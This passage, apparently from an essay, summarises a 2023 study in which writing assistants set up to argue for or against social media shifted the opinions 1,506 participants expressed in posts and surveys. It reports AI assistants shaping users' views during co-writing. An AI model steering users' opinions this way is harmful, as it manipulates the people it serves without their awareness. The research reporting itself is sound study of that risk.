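The best evidence that different defaults can change people's minds comes from research on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is, and others had one set up to argue the opposite. The assistant affected both the opinions in people's posts and their answers to a survey after the task, but that survey can't show whether they still held those opinions weeks later. An assistant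 can also supply arguments for an opinion about social media, whereas the owner may have no comparable reason for preferring one poster to another.
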